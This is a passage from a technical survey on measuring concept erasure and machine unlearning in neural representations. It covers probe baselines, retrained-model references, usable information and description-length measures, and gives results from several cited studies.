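Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, uses a better reference, a model trained from scratch without those data. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed one class from image networks and trained a linear probe to tell that class from the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the probe scored 83.3% on a network retrained without the class. If the reference were 50%, the extra 33 points would be counted as leftover information about a class the network had never seen. The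 probe can score this high because the features the network learned for separating the other classes also separate the missing one.

Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's probe score from the unlearned network's and call the difference the forgetting gap. On a set of chest X-rays, a network treated with boundary unlearning never named the forgotten class, but the probe still scored 94.7% on it, compared with 79.2% on the retrained network. The gap of 15.5 points measures the information that boundary unlearning failed to remove.

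In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) gave the probe the harder task of naming the class among all ten. On networks retrained without the forgotten class, the probe still recognised that class 77.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 85.2% on the retrained network and 75.0% on the original. This is probably because the retrained network had not fitted the class's training images, so the vectors the probe learned from were more like the vectors it was tested on.

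The reference score has to come from the same test as the score it is compared with. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also retrained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 without one class, but their probe recognised the missing class only 45.1% of the time. They trained the probe for ten passes at a low learning rate, pretrained the network on CIFAR-100 and removed only the airplane class. Any of these choices could explain why their reference is lower than that of Gao and colleagues. Three of the unlearning methods they tested had an output accuracy of 0 on the forgotten class, while the probe recognised it 70.2%, 74.7% and 83.4% of the time. The last figure is 38 points above their reference but only 6 points above that of Gao and colleagues.

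A probe score below the retrained model's can mean that the method damaged the network. Yu and colleagues found this with UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to make the network forget a class. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored 13 points below the retrained model, but the network's accuracy on the remaining classes was 23.3%, against 89.7% after retraining. Gao and colleagues modified UNSIR by tying the output layer to the class means. Their probe recognised the forgotten class only 31.2% of the time, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%. A low probe score can therefore occur with or without damage, and accuracy on the remaining classes shows which is the case. Matching the retrained model is enough if the goal is only to undo the effect of training, but a lower score is better if the goal is to hide the concept from an adversary.

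It is hard to retrain a language model without gender, because so many ordinary words correlate with it. A network with random weights is an easier reference to obtain. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a probe can detect from a language model's vectors that the model has memorised a passage, such as a standard software licence. They measured how well the probe separated memorised passages from rewritten ones, then subtracted how well it separated two sets of rewritten passages. The difference was 0.323 for the small language model Pythia-70M and 0.188 for the same network with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. More than half of the apparent memorisation signal was therefore present without any training.

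### Scores below the baseline

A probe's accuracy can fall below the majority baseline even when the probe has learned something about the concept and its answers are not reversed. At its best threshold for balanced accuracy, the chest-tube probe classifies 72.4% of all X-rays correctly, 17.6 points below the baseline, because that threshold detects more of the rare class but misclassifies more of the common one.

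With two balanced classes, a score well below 50% means that the probe has found a signal but mostly predicts the wrong class from it. This can happen when an eraser over-corrects and moves the class means past each other. A probe trained before the erasure may then fall from 90% to 10%. A new probe would learn the reversed direction and score 90% again, so a new probe scores below chance only when the signal relates to the classes differently in its training and test data.

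Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to remove the difference between memorised and rewritten passages along the direction their probe used. They then trained new probes, each on all but one passage, and every probe misclassified its held-out passage. They report the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy, which is 1 here. An auditor might mistake the raw accuracy of 0 for complete erasure.

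The training data appear to have included the passages later held out from the probe. If so, the reversal is probably the effect described earlier for erasers fitted before the data are split. An adversary could exploit the reversal on passages used in training, but it might not carry over to new ones.

Taking the larger value also inflates the score when no concept information remains. Rupa and Andy calculate that an uninformative probe would average 65.6% with seven held-out passages and 57.2% with thirty. The evaluator can avoid this by using separate selection data to decide whether to reverse the predictions, then scoring them once on the test data.

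### Signed and absolute distances

Avitan and colleagues subtract the majority baseline from the probe's accuracy. They use the absolute difference to choose among edits and to count how often an eraser reaches chance, and they report the signed difference to show when an eraser has pushed accuracy below the baseline.

Signed distances from the baseline can cancel when averaged. For example, +5 and −5 points average to zero, although neither result is at the baseline. Absolute distances cannot cancel, but chance variation raises their average even when there is no leakage. If each accuracy has a standard error of one point, an eraser that leaves no concept information behind will still have an average absolute distance of about 0.8 points.

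The strongest variant of Avitan and colleagues' eraser has an average distance of 0.1 points or less at three of their four limits on damage to other information. Chance variation alone would normally produce a larger distance. Many of the probes may have predicted the majority class every time, which gives a distance of exactly zero, or the average may be low because it comes from the best of sixty rounds.

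Avitan and colleagues also warn that a small average over a few settings is weaker evidence than the same average over all of them. If an eraser does too much damage in the hard settings, those settings are excluded and its average covers only the easy ones. In one of their tables, Obliviator has an average leakage of 0.0 points at the strictest limit, but over only 13 of the 39 settings. In another, its average at the same limit is 4.3 points over all 39. The tables differ in how many settings they count as meeting the limit, so Obliviator appears to erase everything in the first but not in the second.

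### Indicator tasks

Some measures use the vectors directly, without training a classifier. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, call them indicator tasks and found that they can contradict probes. They took BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly about gender, such as "engineer" and "lipstick", and labelled the 10,000 vectors at each end of a gender direction as masculine or feminine. They then applied RLACE, a linear eraser:

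| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Word association test, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Neighbour bias, correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

Erasure is complete according to the probe, but the two indicators hardly change. Levy and colleagues conclude that the remaining bias is nonlinear. The neighbour measure supports this. It correlates each word's original bias with the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, so it works much like a nearest-neighbour probe. However, the data contain a separate vector for every occurrence of a word, so many neighbours may be the same word in other sentences. This would keep the correlation high even if gender no longer generalised across words.

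The association test is weaker evidence. Its effect size is the difference in how masculine and feminine words relate to words about careers and families, divided by the overall spread. If the eraser shrank every association tenfold, the effect size would stay the same.

Levy and colleagues also erased grammatical features such as tense in two ways. In English, the first version seemed better when judged by probes, which scored an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 46.4 after it and 64.2 after the second. The second version did better on the indicator, which finds the word furthest from the rest in sets such as "walked, hiked, strolling, bumped", where "strolling" is the grammatical outlier and "bumped" is the outlier in meaning. The grammatical outlier was furthest from the rest 9.4% of the time before erasure, 20.2% after the first version and 3.6% after the second.

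The rise to 20.2% could come from general damage to the vectors, so it does not show that the first version added grammatical information. Random choice would pick each outlier 25% of the time, and the first version also reduced how often the outlier in meaning was chosen, from 77.5% to 41.1%. Both results moved towards the random rate, as they would if the edit had caused general damage. Indicators also need a zero point. When an indicator disagrees with a probe, that is a reason to try other probe families before deciding which result to believe.

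### What to report

| Score | Zero point | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the most common class | Class shares and the signed distance |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% for two classes | Class weights and how the threshold was chosen |
| AUROC | 0.5 | Positives found at a low false-positive rate |
| Log loss | Best constant prediction | Unit and any correction to the probabilities |
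| Share retained | 0 | Both original scores, without limits |
| Gap to a retrained model | 0 | The reference score and accuracy on other tasks |
| Average over settings | 0 | Signed and absolute averages, and the number of settings |

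## Usable information relative to a class of predictors

A probe's log loss, measured against the best constant guess, estimates a quantity with a theory of its own. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined it for a whole class of predictors at once. Let V be such a class, for example all logistic regressions on the representation. Write H_V(Z | X) for the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach with the representation, and H_V(Z) for the lowest without it. The *usable information* is the difference:

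I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

The class must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction that a member can make, the class must include a member that makes that prediction for every input. Logistic regression meets this condition because it can set all its weights to zero and use only its constant term. Suppose the constant term is removed, 10% of people have the concept, and the vectors contain no information about it. Logistic regression can then do no better than predicting 50% for everyone. Its average loss is 1 bit per person, compared with 0.469 bits for a constant prediction of 10%, so the usable information would appear to be −0.53 bits. When the class meets the condition, usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the representation and the concept are independent.

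If V contains every possible predictor, H_V(Z | X) is simply H(Z | X), so usable information equals mutual information.

If V contains only linear predictors, usable information is zero exactly when the concept is linearly guarded. This follows from the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, whose converse requires only that no linear predictor achieve lower log loss than the best constant predictor.

### Processing can make information usable

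Applying a function to a vector cannot increase its mutual information with the concept, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no mutual information but lets a text classifier use the information the message already contained.

Squaring x is enough for the narrow and wide classes. Logistic regression extracts no information from x, but it extracts all 0.27 bits of the mutual information from x².

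A network's later layers can also make the concept linearly readable again. Two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, which averages 0.80 in the narrow class and 2.39 in the wide one. A linear probe could therefore score at chance on the edited layer and find the concept one layer later. If the model keeps running after the edit, the evaluator should probe the later layers as well. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to the vectors that the already edited model produces.

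### Estimating usable information on held-out data

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give an estimation procedure that needs only two trained models. For erased vectors it works as follows:

1. Train the probe with log loss on the probe training data, using the selection data to decide when to stop.
2. Fit a constant predictor to the same training labels. It gives every example the class shares as probabilities.
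3. For each test example, compute log₂ q(z | x) − log₂ p(z), where q is the probability that the probe gave to the true label and p is the constant predictor's.
4. Average these pointwise values over the test examples.

The pointwise values are worth keeping because they show how the information is distributed across people, which the average does not. With balanced classes, an average of 0.02 bits could mean that the probe predicts everyone's gender with 58% accuracy, or that it predicts gender with certainty for 2% of people and at chance for the rest.

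A pointwise value is negative whenever the probe gives the true label less probability than the constant predictor does. A probe that gives it 30% when the classes are balanced scores −0.74 bits on that example. The average can also be negative, although true usable information cannot, because the procedure scores the probe that training happened to produce and not the best one in the class. When there is no signal, a logistic regression with d weights and n training examples does worse than the constant predictor on new data by about

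d / (2n ln 2) bits.

With 768 weights and 10,000 examples, that is 0.055 bits.

Overfitting of this size can hide real leakage. In the earlier example, the class means lie half a standard deviation apart, the best probe is right 59.9% of the time, and the usable information is about 0.044 bits. A logistic regression trained on 10,000 labels without any penalty would give an estimate of about −0.01 bits on average, even though it would predict the concept correctly about 56% of the time.

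Ethayarajh and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the estimate of usable information was at its lowest for all four models. Test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, because the models had become less sure of the right answers mostly without switching to wrong ones.

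Penalizing large weights or stopping training earlier reduces the problem. The evaluator can also refit the probe's overall scale and constant term on the selection data, which can move an overconfident probe's predictions towards the constant guess. If the estimate is still clearly negative after that, the class shares may differ between the training and test data.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead builds the limited data into its definition of information. Its Bayesian mutual information measures what an agent with finite data gains from an input. An input can make the agent's predictions worse, so a negative value need not be an estimation error.

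### The finite-sample bound

Xu and colleagues prove a bound for a slightly different estimate, which fits the predictors and scores them on the same N examples. If the log probabilities that members of V assign always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|estimate − I_V(X → Z)| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its predictors' log probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The error limit depends on the richness of the class, the most extreme probabilities its predictors may output, the number of examples and the confidence required.

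At the sample sizes common in erasure studies, the bound is loose. If the probe's probabilities are never below 1%, B is about 4.6 in natural-log units. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.36 bits, more than all the information in the narrow and wide classes. For logistic regression on 768 coordinates of variance 1, with a weight vector of length at most 1, a standard limit on R makes the first term about 1.6 bits, although a binary concept carries at most 1 bit. Getting the total below 0.1 bits would take nearly four million examples. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the bound must hold for every distribution.

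Showing that leakage exists doesn't require the complexity term. If a finished probe beats the constant guess on enough fresh examples, predictors in its class can extract at least that much usable information. The complexity of the class matters for a claim of successful erasure, which requires an upper limit on what *any* predictor in the class could extract.

### What log-linear guardedness guarantees downstream

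Ravfogel and colleagues, in their work on log-linear guardedness, examined when erasing gender from vectors also keeps a classifier trained on them for another task from revealing gender. They say that an eraser ε-guards a concept against a class of predictors V if the usable information left in the erased vectors is below ε. Log-linear guardedness is the case where V consists of the log-linear models, which are logistic regressions when there are two classes. If V contained every predictor, guarding the vectors would also guard the classifier's output, since the output is a function of the vectors. This needs a proof when V is smaller, because processing the vectors can create usable information.

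For a binary concept and a binary downstream classifier, they prove it, but only for a simplified class of predictors. Each predictor draws a linear boundary and outputs probability δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other. If these predictors can extract less than ε bits about gender from the vectors, they can also extract less than ε bits from the classifier's output. That output only records which side of a linear boundary the vector is on, so a guess about gender based on it must follow that boundary, reverse it or ignore it, and the class contains all of these rules.

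This simplification changes what the theorem covers. When a model's confidence is fixed, its log loss depends only on how often it is right. For δ above one half, the usable information is

(best accuracy − majority share) × log₂(δ / (1 − δ)).

The theorem is therefore about accuracy, which equal class means do not limit. In the earlier example, where class A is always 0 and class B is −1 four times out of five and +4 otherwise, an ordinary logistic regression gains nothing. Yet the output of a binary classifier that splits the vectors at −0.5 carries 0.61 bits about the class.

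Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version in terms of accuracy, for concepts with two equally common values. For example, if no linear rule predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy, then no binary linear classifier can give a label to women and men at rates that differ by more than 4 percentage points. This holds even if the task is unbalanced, such as when far more of the surgeons are men than women.

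They erased gender from BERT vectors of the biographies with RLACE, then tested binary classifiers on fifteen pairs of occupations. Classifiers trained to tell the two occupations apart leaked little about gender. Classifiers deliberately trained to leak gender leaked some, though less than a linear probe could extract from the unedited vectors.

The guarantee breaks down when the downstream classifier has more than two classes. Suppose the concept is whether two coordinates have the same sign, which no linear predictor can detect. A four-class classifier with the weight vectors

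(1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1)

assigns each point to its quadrant. Anyone who sees the predicted class then knows both signs, so usable information for a linear predictor rises from 0 bits to 1. The four scores are linear functions of the vector and reveal nothing to a linear probe. Choosing the highest score is the nonlinear step that exposes the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a multiclass classifier can do this whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

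On the biographies, they found classifiers with four to eight output labels whose predictions revealed almost all the gender information. They had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary occupation classifier would reveal. *LEACE* points out that a second classifier stacked on the first is not linear. The pair is in effect a small neural network with one hidden unit per label, and a probe with that architecture would be a suitable test if outsiders will see a multiclass classifier's output.

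*LEACE* also reports the gap between women and men in how often an ordinary occupation classifier recognised their true occupation, combined over all occupations. Erasing gender lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but training a new occupation classifier on the erased vectors brought it back to 0.158. None of the guarantees above covers this gap, because it is measured between women and men within the same occupation.

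### Conditional usable information

An adversary often knows something about a person already. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to measure what a representation adds to such knowledge. If B is what the adversary knows, the conditional usable information is

I_V(X → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, X).

To estimate it, the evaluator trains one probe on B and the vector, and another on B with zeros in place of the vector. The estimate is the second probe's held-out log loss minus the first's.

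The difference between two separate scores, I_V(X → Z) − I_V(B → Z), can be misleading. Suppose a person's occupation B and the erased vector X each provide 0.3 bits of usable information about gender Z. The difference is zero whether X only repeats the information in B or adds information about gender that B lacks. The conditional measure is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two contextual layers above a non-contextual one. They measured how much each contextual layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the lowest layer reveals. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap measured by subtraction came from information that the second layer had lost but the lowest layer still supplied.

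Conditional usable information can be large even when ordinary usable information is zero. Code gender Z and occupation B as +1 or −1, with both values of each equally common, and let them match for 75% of people. Suppose the erased vector is the single number

x = Z − 2B.

The representation x averages zero for both genders, so gender is linearly guarded. But Z = x + 2B, where Z is gender and B is occupation, so a linear probe that also receives the occupation recovers gender perfectly. Occupation alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about gender, and x removes all of it, so the conditional usable information is 0.81 bits. The conditional measure is therefore useful when the concept is correlated with a task label or a proxy feature.

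### One number or a curve

A figure for usable information is hard to interpret unless the class of predictors is named. Xu and colleagues showed this by training features to hide attributes such as gender and age from one class, then trying to recover the attributes with other classes. On three datasets, each class usually extracted the least from features trained against that same class. In one case, a two-layer network predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.857 from features trained to hide it from a kernel-weighted vote among examples.

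One can instead measure usable information for a series of predictor classes, each containing the one before. True usable information never falls along such a series. With polynomial predictors, the narrow class (degree one) gives 0 bits, and the wider classes (degree two and above) give 0.27 bits.

The curve can still rise after a flat stretch. In an earlier example, x was either +1 or −1 in one class and followed a standard normal distribution in the other. The classes have the same first three moments, so predictors up to degree three extract no usable information from x, and an evaluator who stopped there would report complete erasure. At degree four, the usable information rises to the full 1 bit, because the polynomial (x² − 1)² is zero at exactly +1 and −1 and positive everywhere else.

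Measured curves can also fall, because larger classes overfit more. A fall means that the larger probes were trained on too few labels, and the true values for the larger classes are still at least as high as those for the smaller ones.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity, and summarises the plot by the area under the curve. Computing the area requires an upper limit on complexity, and changing that limit can change which of two erasers looks better. An eraser that leaks a little to every probe can also have the same area as one that leaks nothing to simple probes and a great deal to complex ones, although the difference matters to an adversary. A single number is enough if the evaluator knows which predictors the adversary can use. Otherwise the curve is more informative, especially for comparing erasers whose curves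 cross.

As Hewitt and colleagues note, usable information depends only on the best predictor in the class, however hard that predictor is to learn. So neither the number nor the curve measures how many labelled examples an adversary would need.

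## Description length: how hard the concept is to learn after erasure

Two erased representations can hold the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred labelled examples to find it in one and a hundred thousand in the other. *Codelength*, also called description length, reflects this difference. It is the number of bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the representations. If the concept is easy to learn from the representations, the receiver can soon predict most of the labels, so the message is short.

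### The online code

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The two agree in advance on a probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a division of the examples into blocks.

1. The sender transmits the first block's labels without any prediction. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
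2. Both sides train the probe on that block. They use the same data, procedure and seed, so they get identical probes and never have to send the weights.
3. The sender encodes the second block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on the first two blocks, use it to encode the third, and continue in this way to the end.

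If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ qᵢ(zⱼ | xⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the examples in block i + 1.

Each later block therefore adds to the codelength its size times the probe's average log loss on that block, which the probe has not yet trained on. The codelength is the area under a step plot of this loss against the number of training labels. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, so a probe trained on half of the labels encodes the other half.

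They also use a *variational code*, which sends the probe explicitly. The sender transmits a distribution β over weights rather than exact weights. The total code length is KL(β‖α), which measures how far β departs from a distribution α that both sides agreed on in advance, plus the average log loss of probes drawn from β. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, and training removes units that reduce the log loss by less than the bits needed to send them. The online code is easier to run because it uses an ordinary probe.

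Voita and Titov tested both codes on about 950,000 words represented by ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. The control task was the one from Hewitt and Liang, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. The online codelengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
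|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On layers 1 and 2, the accuracies differed by six to eight points, while the codelengths differed by factors of five and six. The variational code gave similar results. It also pruned the layer 0 probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

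Voita and Titov describe codelength as stable across probe settings, and the real tags had a shorter code than the random tags in all ten settings they tried. But the codelength itself varied more for the random tags, which have little regularity for a probe to find. On layer 1, it ranged from 87 to 96 for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the random ones. A well-erased concept probably behaves more like the random tags, so its codelength is likely to depend heavily on the probe.

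### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests two erasers on 1,000 balanced binary labels, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Encoding the first block always takes 1 bit per label.

| Labels in block | Labels used for training | Loss, eraser A | Cost, eraser A | Loss, eraser B | Cost, eraser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.02 | 102 |
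| 200 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.30 | 180 | 0.95 | 570 |
| **Total** | | | **420** | | **972** |

Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Eraser A clearly failed, because a probe on its output shortens the code by 580 bits. Eraser B seems to have removed almost all the information about the concept.

But eraser B's loss is still falling. With 100 labels the probe overfits and does worse than guessing, with 200 it matches guessing, and with 400 it starts to do better. The code doesn't measure how the loss changes after that, because it never scores a probe trained on all 1,000 labels.

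Suppose the evaluator adds blocks of 1,000 and 2,000 labels, and the losses are 0.80 and 0.60. The total is then 972 + 800 + 1,200 = 2,972 bits. A third eraser, whose loss starts the same way but stays at 0.95, would have a total of 972 + 950 + 1,900 = 3,822 bits. The two erasers have identical codelengths at 1,000 labels, but a probe trained on 2,000 labels gains 0.05 bits per person after the third eraser and 0.40 after the other. Publishing the loss for each block would show whether the loss was still falling.

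### Codelength after adversarial and rate-distortion erasure

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) trained a small "scrubber" network to edit BERT's vectors so that a co-trained classifier could not predict a protected attribute. Separate probes were then trained to predict gender in the biographies and race in tweets. The paper reports codelengths without a unit, but the values are consistent with thousands of bits.

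| Vectors | Gender, F1 | Gender, codelength | Race, F1 | Race, codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 99.2 | 27.6 | 74.3 | 242.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the task only | 62.3 | 448.9 | 81.7 | 176.2 |
| Fine-tuned with the scrubber | 57.1 | 449.5 | 58.2 | 290.6 |

For race, the code was 65% longer after scrubbing than after fine-tuning alone. For gender, nearly all of the increase came from fine-tuning the model to predict occupations, which is not an erasure method. The scrubber added only 0.1%, although the probe's F1 fell by five points.

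These codes are also inefficient. There were about 166,000 training tweets, so 290.6 thousand bits is 1.75 bits per tweet, whereas sending the race labels without a probe would take 1 bit per tweet. Yet the probe's F1 was eight points above the 50 expected from random guessing. The code was probably this long because the probe was overconfident. The probe came from a standard software package with its default settings, and confident wrong predictions add many bits under log loss. Once a code is longer than the uncoded labels, any further increase in length reflects the probe's confidence more than the eraser's effect.

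Rate-distortion erasers use a different code length as their training objective. It counts the bits needed to store the *vectors*, not the labels. For n vectors of d numbers, arranged as the columns of a matrix X and stored with permitted error s, it is approximately

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / (n s²)) XXᵀ)

bits per vector. R is large when the vectors are spread out in many directions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, propose FaRM, which trains a network to increase R within each gender so that neither gender's vectors form a compact group.

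A test on GloVe word vectors compared FaRM with INLP, an earlier eraser that repeatedly removes the directions a linear classifier uses. A neural-network probe's accuracy on gender was 100% before erasure, 86.3% after INLP and 53.9% after FaRM. The corresponding codelengths were 0.1, 8.6 and 24.6, so accuracy and codelength put the erasers in the same order here.

Codelength and probe F1 rank the two methods differently on the biographies. With FaRM adapted to preserve occupation, the codelength for gender was 460.3, longer than the scrubber's 449.5. But the probe's F1 was farther from the majority baseline, at 7.4 points compared with 3.1 for the scrubber. The reported gaps appear to be absolute, so FaRM's F1 could be below the baseline.

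Another of their results suggests that such codes can be much longer than the shortest possible. For a fine-tuned BERT on a set of tweets, the codelength was 196.4 for the author's age group but only 117.2 for age group and gender together. If both figures cover the same tweets, the sender could have transmitted the ages with a shorter code by sending age and gender together.

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) describes a later eraser of this kind that can also erase concepts that are not categories. The online code above needs a fixed list of labels, so an evaluator would first have to divide such a concept's values into ranges.

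### When debiasing makes the bias easier to extract

Debiasing a model's predictions can leave more of the unwanted information in its vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Debiasing methods train a weak model to capture this shortcut, then use its predictions to reduce the main model's reliance on the shortcut.

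Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear probe to detect word overlap from the vectors. They report *compression*, the length of the uncoded labels divided by the codelength, which is higher when the bias is easier to extract. On one large dataset, compression was 3.2 for an ordinary fine-tuned model and between 3.6 and 4.9 for eight debiased ones. The code at 4.9 is about 35% shorter than at 3.2. Debiasing also raised accuracy on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut, from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%.

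In six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, models that resisted the bias better tended to have higher compression. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and on a second dataset two of the seven debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary model. The more convincing evidence comes from strengthening a single debiasing method in steps, which made word overlap progressively easier to extract.

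These methods aim to change predictions, not to erase anything from the vectors, so the result does not show that erasers make concepts easier to learn. It does show that better behaviour is not evidence of erasure. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) similarly concludes that a model is still biased if gender debiasing improves measures of its output but does not lower compression.

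A compression of 1 should mean that the probe learned nothing, but a BERT with random weights scored about 1.4, so the absolute values need care. Random features may retain some information, or the units may be mismatched. An uninformative probe would score 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 if the uncoded labels were counted in bits and the probe's loss in nats. This mismatch would scale every model's value equally, so comparisons between models would still hold.

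### LEACE on images

Quirke and Belrose applied LEACE directly to images, with the image's own class as the concept. They then trained whole networks from scratch, so the network itself served as the probe. The codelengths for a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with every pixel rescaled to equal variance, have no stated unit:

| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
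| Simple feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 19% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 17% |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 2% |

Quirke and Belrose found longer codes after LEACE on all three image collections, and concluded that LEACE reliably makes a concept harder to learn. Making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 units did not shorten the codes. They describe the effect as roughly equal across architectures, but in this table the increase ranges from 2% to 19%, and for ConvNeXt it is within the variation between training runs. LEACE equalises the class means, so it has little effect on a network that barely relies on them.

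A longer code does not always mean less information. Their quadratic eraser can add label information. Swin networks had a longer code after it than on the unedited images, about as long as after LEACE, even though they ended with a lower loss.

### What a longer code shows

A short code is good evidence of leakage, because the average saving per label is a lower bound on the mutual information, as is the saving in a single probe's log loss. Eraser A's saving of 580 bits on 1,000 labels implies at least about 0.58 bits of mutual information per label, apart from sampling error.

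A long code can mean either that there is little to learn or that learning is expensive. As the previous section showed, overfitting costs an unpenalised logistic regression with d weights and n training labels about d/(2n ln 2) bits per label. Adding this up while the data double from n to 2n gives

d/2 bits,

or 384 bits for vectors of 768 numbers. This assumes that the sender and receiver retrain the probe after every label. If they send the n new labels as a single block, using the probe trained on the first n, the cost is instead

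n × d/(2n ln 2) = d/(2 ln 2) ≈ 554 bits.

The block schedule alone therefore adds 170 bits each time the number of labels doubles. Going from 4,000 labels to 64,000 takes four doublings, so it adds about 680 bits, although nothing about the vectors has changed.

Codelengths from data sets of different sizes are not comparable even after dividing by the number of labels. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report codelength per 1,000 labels to allow such comparisons, but their data sets range from 3,500 to 257,000 training examples. The final probe on the largest set trains on about seventy times as many labels as the final probe on the smallest, which can lower the average codelength per label even if the concept is equally well hidden in both.

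The order of the examples matters too, especially in small data sets, because the early probes depend on which few examples come first. Averaging over several random orders reduces this effect. As with any split of the data, all of one person's examples should stay in the same block, or the code will be too short.

The data used to fit the eraser can bias the codelength in the opposite direction. Fitting LEACE to all the blocks together causes the reversal described earlier for erasers fitted before the data are split, and makes a linear probe's code too long. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues computed their codelengths on the training set, so their figures may also understate what a probe would learn from data about new people.

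To separate the difficulty of learning a concept from the uncertainty that remains after training, Voita and Titov take the online codelength and subtract the log loss of a probe trained on all the data. The difference estimates the codelength of the model. For erasure, it is better to measure the final loss on held-out examples, because a large probe can memorise its training labels and make the remaining uncertainty look like zero.

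### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that codelength depends on the size of the data set, so the ranking of two representations can change as data are added. In their experiment on handwritten digits, an eight-number summary of each image had the shortest code with 60 labelled images, at 94 units, compared with 123 for features from a network trained on photographs and 147 for the raw pixels. With 31,936 images, the network's features had the shortest code, at 2,165 units, compared with 4,898 for the summary and 5,002 for the pixels.

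They also give a theoretical example in which the change is extreme. Each input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the label says whether a fixed, hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string. The noisy copy helps predict the label with very few training examples, but the predictions never become perfect. The raw string is almost no help until the training set contains d linearly independent examples, when solving a system of equations gives the label exactly. An eraser that replaced the noisy copy with the raw string would therefore seem to work very well in a test with few training examples, even though it had made the concept perfectly predictable. A neural-network probe might miss this even with far more data, because it would have to learn the rule gradually.

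Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the predictor instead of the amount of data. Let L(n) be the expected log loss of a probe trained on n labels, and let ε be the loss that counts as success. Their two measures are

surplus description length = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε),

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

Surplus description length is the area between the learning curve, which plots the probe's loss against the number of labels, and a line at the target loss ε. The ε sample complexity is the number of labels at which the curve reaches that line. If the data run out before then, the evaluator reports a lower bound for each measure.

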